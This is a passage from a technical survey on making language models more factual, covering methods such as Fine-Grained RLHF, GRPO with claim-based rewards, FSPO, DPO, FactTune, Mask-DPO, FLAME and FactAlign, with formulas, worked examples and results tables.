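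Annotators marked errors in answers from T5-large, a small Google model that had undergone SFT on 1,000 examples. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so Wu and colleagues scored facts by sentence. The same annotators also ranked four answers per question to provide ordinary RLHF data for comparison. Marking errors took as long as ranking, about six minutes per question, and cost the same, $1.65.

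In human and automatic evaluations, Fine-Grained RLHF did better than both SFT and preference-based RLHF on all three error types. Wu and colleagues also found that the reward models conflict, so training has to trade some goals off against others. In a separate experiment on toxic language, they applied the same automatic toxicity detector either to the whole text or after each sentence. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 for GPT-2 before this training to 0.130 with one score per text and 0.081 with one score per sentence. Because the detector was the same, this is good evidence that more local rewards help by themselves.

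The factual result is weaker evidence about answers from memory, because the experiment measured whether a model reports a supplied text correctly. The policy received the relevant passages along with the question, and the annotators judged facts against those passages. The reference answers were also short, averaging about 65 words. The method is still RLHF, since all three reward models were trained on human annotations.

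### When the reward model doesn't know the subject

A learned reward model can assess a claim without consulting a source only if it already contains some information about the subject. Kang and colleagues found that on unfamiliar subjects, its scores default to those that unfamiliar examples received in training. It predicted high scores for unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones, when all of those examples had been correct, and low scores when all had been false.

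A reward model does more harm by overrating false claims than by underrating true ones. If it scores a false claim as true, the policy gets more reward for including the claim than for leaving it out, so training encourages the policy to make up more claims on subjects where both models lack the facts. Underrating a true claim only teaches the policy to omit it.

Kang and colleagues avoided overrating by changing whose answers the reward model trains on. A reward model for Llama 2 might ordinarily train on answers from some other source, such as GPT-3.5. That stronger model will often be right about obscure subjects, so Llama 2 sees high scores on claims that it can't verify and learns to trust such claims in general. The conservative reward model trains on Llama 2's own answers instead. Its construction has four steps:

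1. Fine-tune Llama 2 to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have it write answers to a set of prompts.
3. Check the answers with FActScore and give each one +2 for every true fact and −3 for every false fact.
4. Train a reward model, also built from Llama 2, to predict these scores.

The model that writes the answers and the model that judges them are built from the same pre-trained model, so the writing model makes many mistakes on subjects that are unfamiliar to the judging model. Answers on those subjects therefore tend to have low scores, and the judging model learns to score unfamiliar material lower.

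FActScore, using GPT-3.5, supplied all the labels for the reward model, and no person marked or ranked an answer. The method is therefore reinforcement learning with a factual reward rather than human feedback, although it uses the same PPO algorithm as OpenAI's InstructGPT. Kang and colleagues used a learned reward model because running FActScore on every answer during PPO would have been too slow and expensive. Each reward model needed only 10,000 labelled examples per task.

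| Average share of true facts | SFT | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

A model can raise these shares by writing less, so the counts matter too. Kang and colleagues plotted the numbers of true and false facts separately at different levels of familiarity. At every level, conservative RL produced at least as many true facts as SFT and far fewer false ones. It produced about as many true facts as standard RL, again with far fewer false ones. By this measure, most of the gain came from producing fewer false facts.

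With a reward of +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. A claim with a 53% chance of being true loses about a third of a point on average, so the biographies from standard RL still contained many claims that should have been omitted to increase the reward. A claim with a 64% chance of being true gains slightly on average.

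However, these answers were short. The SFT targets were the first sentences of Wikipedia entries, and the published examples are about a sentence long. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them, while the conservative RL model reduced the premise to two elderly sisters living together in Maine. It is unclear whether the approach would work as well for an answer with forty claims. Training on Llama 2's answers also changes two things at once. It lowers the scores for unfamiliar subjects and exposes the reward model to the kind of text it will later judge, so some of the reward model's advantage may come from that closer match.

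### Comparing several answers to the same prompt

A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes it simpler to train on automatic checks. GRPO, which researchers introduced in the DeepSeekMath project, does without PPO's value model, which is typically as large as the policy. Instead, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the estimate of how much to expect. Each answer's advantage is

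$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation. Training then uses these advantages as PPO does, with the same limit on each update.

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write notes of conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o extracts the claims from both the conversation and the note. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that appear in the note. The reward is ten times their F1 score. This measure of recall needs no target number $K$, because the conversation provides a list of what belongs in the note.

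They generated three notes per conversation. With invented scores, one group might look like this:

| Note | F1 | Reward | Reward minus the mean of 6.8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 8.0 | +1.2 | +1.12 |
| B | 0.70 | 7.0 | +0.2 | +0.19 |
| C | 0.54 | 5.4 | −1.4 | −1.31 |

Training would raise the probability of note A, barely change that of note B and lower that of note C. Jhaveri and colleagues used a simpler form of GRPO that stops at the fourth column, without dividing by the standard deviation. They also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 fell below 0.6. Note C's reward would then be zero, the mean would fall to 5, and the differences from the mean would become +3, +2 and −5. This version reached a similar final score after two passes through the data instead of three.

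On held-out conversations from the same dataset, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and recall from 65.2% to 69.7%. Recall rose in both cases, so the model didn't gain precision simply by leaving things out.

The same checker supplied both the reward and these scores, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write notes that suit the checker. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training. It counted fewer hallucinations in the new notes and preferred them for completeness and brevity, but on factuality it preferred the old and new notes almost equally often. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in completeness. Both gains concern faithfulness to the conversation, since the model didn't have to recall any facts.

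This training is also reinforcement learning with a factual reward, because it used no human preferences or learned reward model. When a model writes biographies from memory, the checker must find outside evidence. Chen and colleagues use a reward that combines precision, level of detail and relevance.

GRPO has two limitations that matter for accuracy. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The advantage also applies to the whole answer, like the single score in ordinary RLHF, so false claims in an answer receive the same advantage as true ones.

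### Right answers from false reasoning

Developers have used GRPO and similar algorithms mainly to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the outcome. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common version gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and most such set-ups need no learned reward model. Outcome-based rewards suit mathematics and programming, but they ignore false statements in the intermediate steps.

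*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared models with and without this kind of training on three hallucination benchmarks. TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a Chinese counterpart, measure the share of truthful answers. HaluEval-QA measures how often a model picks the correct answer from two candidates.

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
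| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training greatly increases hallucination. DeepSeek's pair of models fits that conclusion, but OpenAI's does not, because o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The steepest declines occurred in the "distilled" models, which learned by imitating 800,000 samples of reasoning data from DeepSeek-R1. This is supervised training on a larger model's answers, which Schulman expected to teach guessing, so the distilled models' results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning. Ignorance alone also can't explain the score of 11.6%, because random choice would get half the questions on that test right. Unfinished or badly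 formatted answers may be part of the reason.

To find the source of the errors, Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not. Most failures came from incorrect reasoning steps. In others, the reasoning was right but the final answer contradicted it, or the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning.

Li and Ng also offer a theoretical account of how outcome-only rewards lead to hallucination. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives a correct answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer earns 0 and produces no update, so the model learns only from the fraction $p$ of its attempts that are correct. The variance of the update relative to its squared average is $(1-p)/p$. This is 1 when $p$ is one half, but 99 when $p$ is 1%, so on hard questions most attempts produce no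 update and a few produce large ones. To find correct answers, the model must keep trying varied ones, which Li and Ng argue raises the risk of hallucination. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no update that would change its answer.

This reasoning explains why outcome rewards may fail to remove errors. It explains less convincingly why errors increase, since a model that receives no update doesn't change. The argument about variety shows that the model needs to explore during training, but doesn't prove that it will keep making things up afterwards.

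### Correcting each step

Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks every sentence of the reasoning. Their training questions come with Wikipedia passages, which are not included in the prompt to the model being trained. An automatic checker compares each sentence with the passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with a remark such as "Wait". The reward for the whole answer is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final result is correct.

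FSPO then computes GRPO advantages from the combined rewards and changes their signs sentence by sentence. If an answer's advantage is $A$, every token in a supported sentence receives $+|A|$ and every token in a contradicted sentence receives $-|A|$. Neutral sentences keep $A$.

Suppose that the question is which river runs through the city where Chopin died, and that the policy writes these four answers:

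| Reasoning | Final answer | Outcome-only GRPO, both sentences | FSPO, sentence 1 | FSPO, sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopin died in Paris. The Seine runs through Paris. | Seine | +1 | +1.51 | +1.51 |
| Chopin died in Rouen. The Seine runs through Rouen. | Seine | +1 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Chopin died in Paris. The Loire runs through Paris. | Loire | −1 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| Chopin died in Warsaw. The Vistula runs through Warsaw. | Vistula | −1 | −0.90 | +0.90 |

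Outcome-only GRPO reinforces the false claim that Chopin died in Rouen, because it happens to lead to the right river. It also discourages the true statement about Paris in the third answer. FSPO reverses both effects. But it also reinforces the sentence about the Vistula, which is true but doesn't help answer the question, three times as strongly as the true sentence about Rouen in a better answer. This happens because FSPO rewards sentences that the evidence supports, whether or not they are useful. FSPO also doesn't help when every answer in the group earns the same combined reward, because every advantage is then zero and changing its sign has no effect.

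Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 knowledge questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had the best result. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Its score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems also rose, from 35.7% to 75.5%.

These gains include everything the model learned during training, so the comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same data is more informative. Li and Ng tested one version that rewarded only the final answer and another that added the sentence scores to the reward but did not adjust the advantages. FSPO beat both on HaluEval-QA and on the mathematics problems. All three used the same basic algorithm, and the second version used the same checks as FSPO, so it evidently matters which tokens receive the reward as well as what the reward measures.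 FSPO's answers were about as long as those from GRPO but had a higher factuality score, so the model probably did not improve merely by writing less.

FSPO also uses reinforcement learning with a factual reward, and no humans scored the answers. But its benchmarks use short answers or a choice between two options, so its success there doesn't establish that it would make a long biography more accurate.

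Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of a factual reward either. The o1 model scores higher than GPT-4o, but this could be due to changes in its training other than its use of reinforcement learning. The hallucination rates in system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with new models, have the same weakness. A new model may differ from its predecessor in its pre-training data, SFT examples and rewards, and may also search the web or decline more questions, all of which can affect its error rate. To measure the effect of a factual reward, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in that reward and publish the results for both.

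## How does DPO train a model to be more factual?

DPO can make a model more factual if the preferred answer in each training pair has a smaller share of false claims than the rejected one. An automatic fact-checker can rank the answers before training begins. In reinforcement learning with a factual reward, the checker or a reward model has to score new answers throughout training.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

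Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as RLHF, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, usually the SFT model. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because that would mean summing over every text the model could write.

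DPO avoids having to compute $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

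This formula contains only the probabilities of two language models, so there is no need for a separate reward model. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With $h(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h(x,y_w) - \beta\, h(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

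Suppose a prompt asks which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. The better answer is "the cello", the worse one is "the flute", and $\beta$ is 0.5. The probabilities below are invented.

| | "The cello" | "The flute" | Loss | Weight of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Outcome A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| Outcome B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.33 |

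Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. In outcome A, the probability of the right answer has doubled and that of the wrong answer has halved. The difference between the log-ratios is $\log 2 - \log 0.5 = 1.386$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.693, $\sigma(0.693)$ is 2/3, and the loss is $-\log(2/3) = 0.405$.

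The last column is the weight $\sigma(\beta h(x,y_l) - \beta h(x,y_w))$, which multiplies each update. It is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

Outcome B has the same loss as outcome A, although the correct answer is now half as probable as before. The loss depends only on how the two answers have moved relative to each other. The missing probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which no checker has examined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, describes a tendency in this direction: DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer faster than it raises that of the preferred one. (The survey states the inequality for derivatives with respect to log-probabilities, which are in fact equal in size.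 It holds for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves when the preferred answer is the more probable one.)

RLHF and DPO therefore have the same ideal solution for the same preferences, but they can produce different models because PPO keeps scoring new answers from the model as it changes, while standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. Neither objective has a term for truth, so DPO doesn't correct errors that human raters overlook. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and did not measure factual accuracy.

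### Ranking answers without human labels

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, a method that needs only a list of prompts to build pairs of answers ranked by accuracy. The model writes several answers to each prompt, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a scorer estimates how likely each claim is to be true. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher average score becomes the preferred answer, and tied pairs are discarded.

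Tian and colleagues collected ten short biographies of each of 296 people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they collected six answers to each of six questions. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person and six answers make 15 pairs per question, so there were up to 13,320 pairs of biographies and up to 13,500 pairs of medical answers.

In one illustration, the model writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951, is a renowned flutist and has recorded with the violinist Lang Lang. Paris is right, but Ma was born in 1955 and plays the cello, and Lang Lang is a pianist. A second biography that differed only in calling Ma a cellist would score higher and become the preferred answer.

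Tian and colleagues tried two scorers, one of which was FActScore with a small Llama model judging each claim. Because FActScore relies on Wikipedia, it limits training to subjects that have a good reference text.

The other scorer measures how consistently a model answers questions about a claim, without using a reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a Llama model answers it 20 times, and a program groups the answers that agree. The score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 11 of 20 answers give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth and the rest give various other years, the claim about his birth scores 0.55. If 19 of 20 name the cello, the claim about his instrument scores 0.95. An ambiguous question can lower the score. If the question is "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, even if it consistently names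 the cello when asked which instrument he plays.

This method works only to the extent that a model's more consistent answers are also more accurate. If the model repeats the same misconception 20 times, the misconception gets a perfect score. The rule also measures how consistently the model answers the question, without checking whether the claim matches those answers. In the example, a biography that called Ma a flutist would also score 0.95 on that point, because 19 of the 20 answers agree with each other. The rule is still useful because the biography and the 20 answers usually come from similar models, so when the answers are consistent, the claim will usually match them.

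The scorer's design affected the results on biographies. When the scorer turned claims into questions, 84.0% of the trained model's claims were correct, compared with 69.3% when it only resampled the names in the text. Grouping answers by simple word matching gave 84.0%, compared with 79.4% when GPT-3.5 judged which answers agreed. Neither choice made much difference on medical questions. Tian and colleagues report that FactTune cut error rates by more than half for biographies and by 20–30% for medical questions.

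### The cost of ranking whole answers

The ranking applies to a whole answer, although most answers contain both true and false sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, make the consequence explicit by writing the log-ratio of an answer as a sum over its sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$h(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

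DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer and lowers that of the whole rejected one. If the preferred answer is a musician's biography with the right instrument and the wrong birth year, training reinforces both details. Training also discourages correct details in the rejected biography, such as the right birthplace.

Plain DPO can still improve accuracy because, with enough pairs, some of these errors average out. A false claim lowers the score of any answer that contains it, so it turns up more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. But a false claim that tends to occur in otherwise accurate biographies may still become more probable. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) makes the same objection to GRPO for models that describe images, where the false content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer.

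Chen and colleagues point out that the more factual of two answers is often the shorter one, because it leaves out the false statements. DPO can then lower its loss by making all answers shorter. To prevent this, they drew ten answers per prompt, scored them with VeriScore and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to exceed 0.1, and the preferred answer's length had to be within 10% of the rejected answer's. This left them with 3,700 pairs.

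DPO can also pick up the style of the preferred answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses synthetic pairs to update what a model knows. The preferred answers follow a short template, and many rejected ones are long. Plain DPO cut the model's answers to 15 words. In one published example, the model left out its reasoning and chose the wrong option. The corrected method made answers too long instead. They averaged 200 words at its best point and 382 at the end of training, and some ran past 1,000 words by repeating the same phrase.

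### Unfamiliar facts: the FLAME pilot study

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on answers it wrote with access to retrieved documents made it less factual, even though those answers should be more accurate than ones written from memory. They trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people and measured FActScore on biographies of 183 others. The model itself had written the training biographies, some from memory and others with retrieved documents.

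| Model | Precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained model with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers its own, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval answer preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

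The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but SFT on them made the model slightly less accurate, and DPO with them as the preferred answers made it much less accurate. Lin and colleagues infer that these biographies contained facts unfamiliar to the model, so training encouraged it to write about things it didn't know. Schulman described this mechanism for SFT, and the pilot study extends it to preference training.

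Another feature of the data may have added to the damage. The preferred answer always came from the model with retrieval and the rejected one from the model without it, so DPO could lower its loss by teaching the model to imitate the style of answers written with retrieval. Consistent with this, biographies written after DPO had about ten more claims than those from the corresponding SFT model, but fewer correct ones.

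Gu and colleagues found a similar result with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they included a reference document in the prompt for the preferred answers only, training lowered the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 39.4% and more than doubled the number of sentences. Training on answers from a different model, InternLM2 7B, raised the share of correct sentences to 59.4%, compared with 77.5% for Llama's own answers.

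### How FLAME separates factual instructions from the rest

The pilot study covered only biographies, but an assistant also has to write stories and give advice. FLAME therefore starts by prompting the model to identify which instructions call for a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee rather than a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

Lin and colleagues then changed both stages of training for Llama 2 70B. In SFT, the model learned from human answers to the non-factual instructions and from answers the pre-trained model had generated to the factual ones. In DPO, it learned from two sets of answer pairs. For the first set, the SFT model judged which answers followed the instruction better. The second set covered only factual instructions, and each pair contained the answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims. Lin and colleagues discarded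 a pair from this second set if its answers differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale for following instructions.

The table gives their results on biographies, together with win rates over the standard pipeline on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Precision | Correct / false claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
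| Standard SFT, then standard DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, then DPO on factual pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME SFT, then standard DPO | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
| FLAME SFT, then DPO on both sets | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Compared with standard SFT, standard DPO raised the win rate but lowered precision. DPO on factual pairs alone raised both, but it raised the win rate less than standard DPO did. The full FLAME procedure raised precision by 5.6 points over the standard pipeline without lowering the win rate.

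Most of that gain on biographies came from SFT. Changing the SFT data alone raised the final precision from 42.3% to 46.3%, and the factual DPO pairs added the remaining 1.6 points. On the factual instructions in AlpacaEval, the pairs contributed more than SFT, adding 4.8 points compared with 2.3. FLAME's results therefore support avoiding unfamiliar facts in both SFT and DPO. None of the trained models matched the 53.1% precision of the pre-trained model with five example biographies in its prompt, although that model wrote only about 29 claims per biography.

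Two refinements did not help. Using every pair with a clear difference in accuracy, instead of only the best and worst answers, increased the number of pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 but left precision almost unchanged. Excluding sentences such as "Of course" from the fact-check lowered precision by about two points, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences needed checking.

FLAME still ranks whole answers. In the published examples, the model trained with FLAME made fewer errors about a little-known actress, Marianne McAndrew, by giving less detail. Its biography of the better-known actor Ji Sung stayed long and mostly correct.

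### FactAlign: labels for single sentences

DPO is hard to apply to single sentences because it needs two alternatives in the same context. For example, the third sentences of two biographies follow different text, so they don't make a proper pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by training on individual answers, each labeled good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

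KTO gives each answer a value:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_c\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_r\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h(x,y))\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average, and the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ set how much good and bad examples count. Training increases the value, which pushes the log-ratio above $z_0$ for good answers and below it for bad ones. In tests on mathematics and general answer quality, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO when trained on up to 90% fewer good examples, which is useful when a fact-checker labels most of the data as bad.

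In FactAlign, Huang and Chen applied KTO to both whole answers and individual sentences. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. A sentence, which is given the prompt and preceding sentences as context, counts as good only if the evidence supports all of its claims. The total loss is the answer loss plus twice the sentence loss. Training also includes general preference data to keep the model helpful. In each of three rounds, the model writes new answers and the checker labels them, so the data stay closer to what the model currently writes.

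| | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B after SFT | 61.7% | 77.4% | 66.8 | 15 |
| with FactAlign | 86.5% | 79.6% | 135.1 | 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9% | 74.4% | 81.5 | 21 |
| with FactAlign | 82.3% | 78.3% | 106.7 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | 80.0% | 71.9% | 121.5 | 34 |
| with FactAlign | 87.3% | 78.5% | 132.6 | 29 |

The last column multiplies the average number of claims by the average unsupported share. Gemma's large gain in F1 came mostly from writing twice as much, and the number of unsupported claims nearly doubled. The label for whole answers encourages longer answers. An answer with no incorrect claims still needs more than 60 claims for its F1@100 to exceed 0.75, so an accurate answer with 50 claims counts as bad. For Llama 3, which already wrote long answers, FactAlign slightly increased the number of claims and reduced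 the number of unsupported ones.

Removing the sentence labels shows their effect more clearly. After one round of training, Gemma's precision was 78.4% with the labels and 73.3% without them. With general preference data alone, it was 69.9%, below the SFT model's 77.4%, another case of ordinary preference training making long answers less accurate. But Gemma also did badly without the general data, often repeating itself. Huang and Chen report that the sentence-level loss sometimes made training unstable.

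### Mask-DPO: leaving out the misleading sentences

Gu and colleagues kept DPO's pairs and removed the sentences that send the wrong signal. A model called ANAH-v2 marks each sentence as correct or hallucinated. For each question, the answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. Mask-DPO then counts only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the hallucinated ones in the rejected answer:

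$$L_{\text{Mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}(y_w)} h_i \;-\; \beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false}(y_l)} h_j\right)\right]$$

Suppose the preferred biography says that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello and was born in 1951, and the rejected one says that he plays the flute and was born in Paris, with each claim in its own sentence. Plain DPO would encourage the wrong birth year and discourage the right birthplace. Mask-DPO ignores those two sentences, so it encourages only the sentence about the cello and discourages only the one about the flute. The ignored sentences stay in the text as context for later ones, so the model still learns how to continue after a false statement.

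Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics.

| | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Correct / false sentences | FActScore on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 461 / 476 | 19.4% |
| FactTune (pairs ranked by FActScore) | 56.8% | 657 / 499 | 22.7% |
| Plain DPO (pairs ranked by ANAH-v2) | 68.4% | 447 / 206 | 23.4% |
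| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 548 / 161 | 25.6% |

Plain DPO and Mask-DPO used the same checker, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the mask. The mask raised the share of correct sentences by 9 points and also increased their number. However, ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and graded these results. On FActScore, which was not used in training, the mask gained only 2 points. Both measures show an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

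FactTune and plain DPO used the same algorithm but different checkers to rank their training pairs. Their results differ by more than 11 points on one measure and less than 1 on the other. Neither measure is independent, because each had also ranked the training pairs for one of the two models. Plain DPO scored higher even on FActScore, which had ranked FactTune's pairs. Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice of checker has an obvious effect on the outcome, though the size of that effect remains unclear.

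On biographies, a task outside its training data, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune scored almost as high, 38.0%, and kept more of the correct claims, 15.9 per biography. Mask-DPO's mask is supposed to protect true statements in rejected answers, but the model still made fewer true statements on this task.

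Gu and colleagues also asked whether factual training changes a model's internal knowledge or only which answers it tends to produce. They drew up to 256 answers per question and kept the most accurate. If training only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. With one attempt, the untrained model scored 47.8% and the trained one 70.7%. With 256, the scores were 81.0% and 94.1%. Gu and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that training changed the model's internal knowledge. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because the gap narrowed from 23 points to 13, and the trained model's answers in the main test had fewer sentences, which makes an error-free answer easier to find by chance.

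With the same number of training questions, covering many topics worked better than asking several questions about each. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics.

### Other ways to build the pairs

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from ordinary preference data and adds a true-or-false label to each answer. Its method, F-DPO, swaps the pair if raters preferred the false answer, and adds a margin to the loss to give more emphasis to differences in correctness. Labeling whole answers takes less work than checking every sentence, but a single label captures little about a biography with thirty true claims and two false ones. *MR-Align* (2025) instead adapts KTO to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

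Another solution is to make the two answers nearly identical. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on pairs that differ in one small detail, such as a number. The tokens before that detail have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel in the DPO loss without a mask. The answers are also almost equal in length, so writing less would barely reduce the loss.

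In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, training on these pairs reduced the rate of detail errors from 0.28 to 0.11, compared with 0.15 for ordinary DPO pairs and 0.19 for SFT. The advantage over ordinary pairs was smaller when the error covered a longer phrase, such as the conditions under which a rule applies. The model was given the regulations, so the test measured faithfulness to a document. For biographies written from memory, a program could make such pairs by changing a date in a sentence that Wikipedia supports, but training would then discourage a mistake that the model might never have made.

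## How do decoding methods try to make answers more factual without retraining?

Decoding methods don't change a trained model's weights, so they can help only when the model already has the right information but ordinary decoding fails to produce it. The two best-known methods, DoLa and inference-time intervention, did well on short questions. On biographies and other long answers, they have made little difference, and in some tests they slightly lowered precision. Combining several drafts of an answer has worked better, but it took about eleven times as long per token.

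### Random sampling and factual-nucleus sampling

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy text tends to repeat itself, which is why many programs use nucleus sampling instead. They rank the tokens by probability, keep the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a set threshold $p$, and draw at random from that group.

Random choice does little harm where many words would fit, but a date usually has only one correct value. Suppose a model has written "Barack Obama was born in" and gives 1961 a probability of 0.6, 1962 a probability of 0.2 and 1963 a probability of 0.12. With $p = 0.9$, the group contains all three years, and the program writes a wrong one 35% of the time, while greedy decoding would always write 1961.

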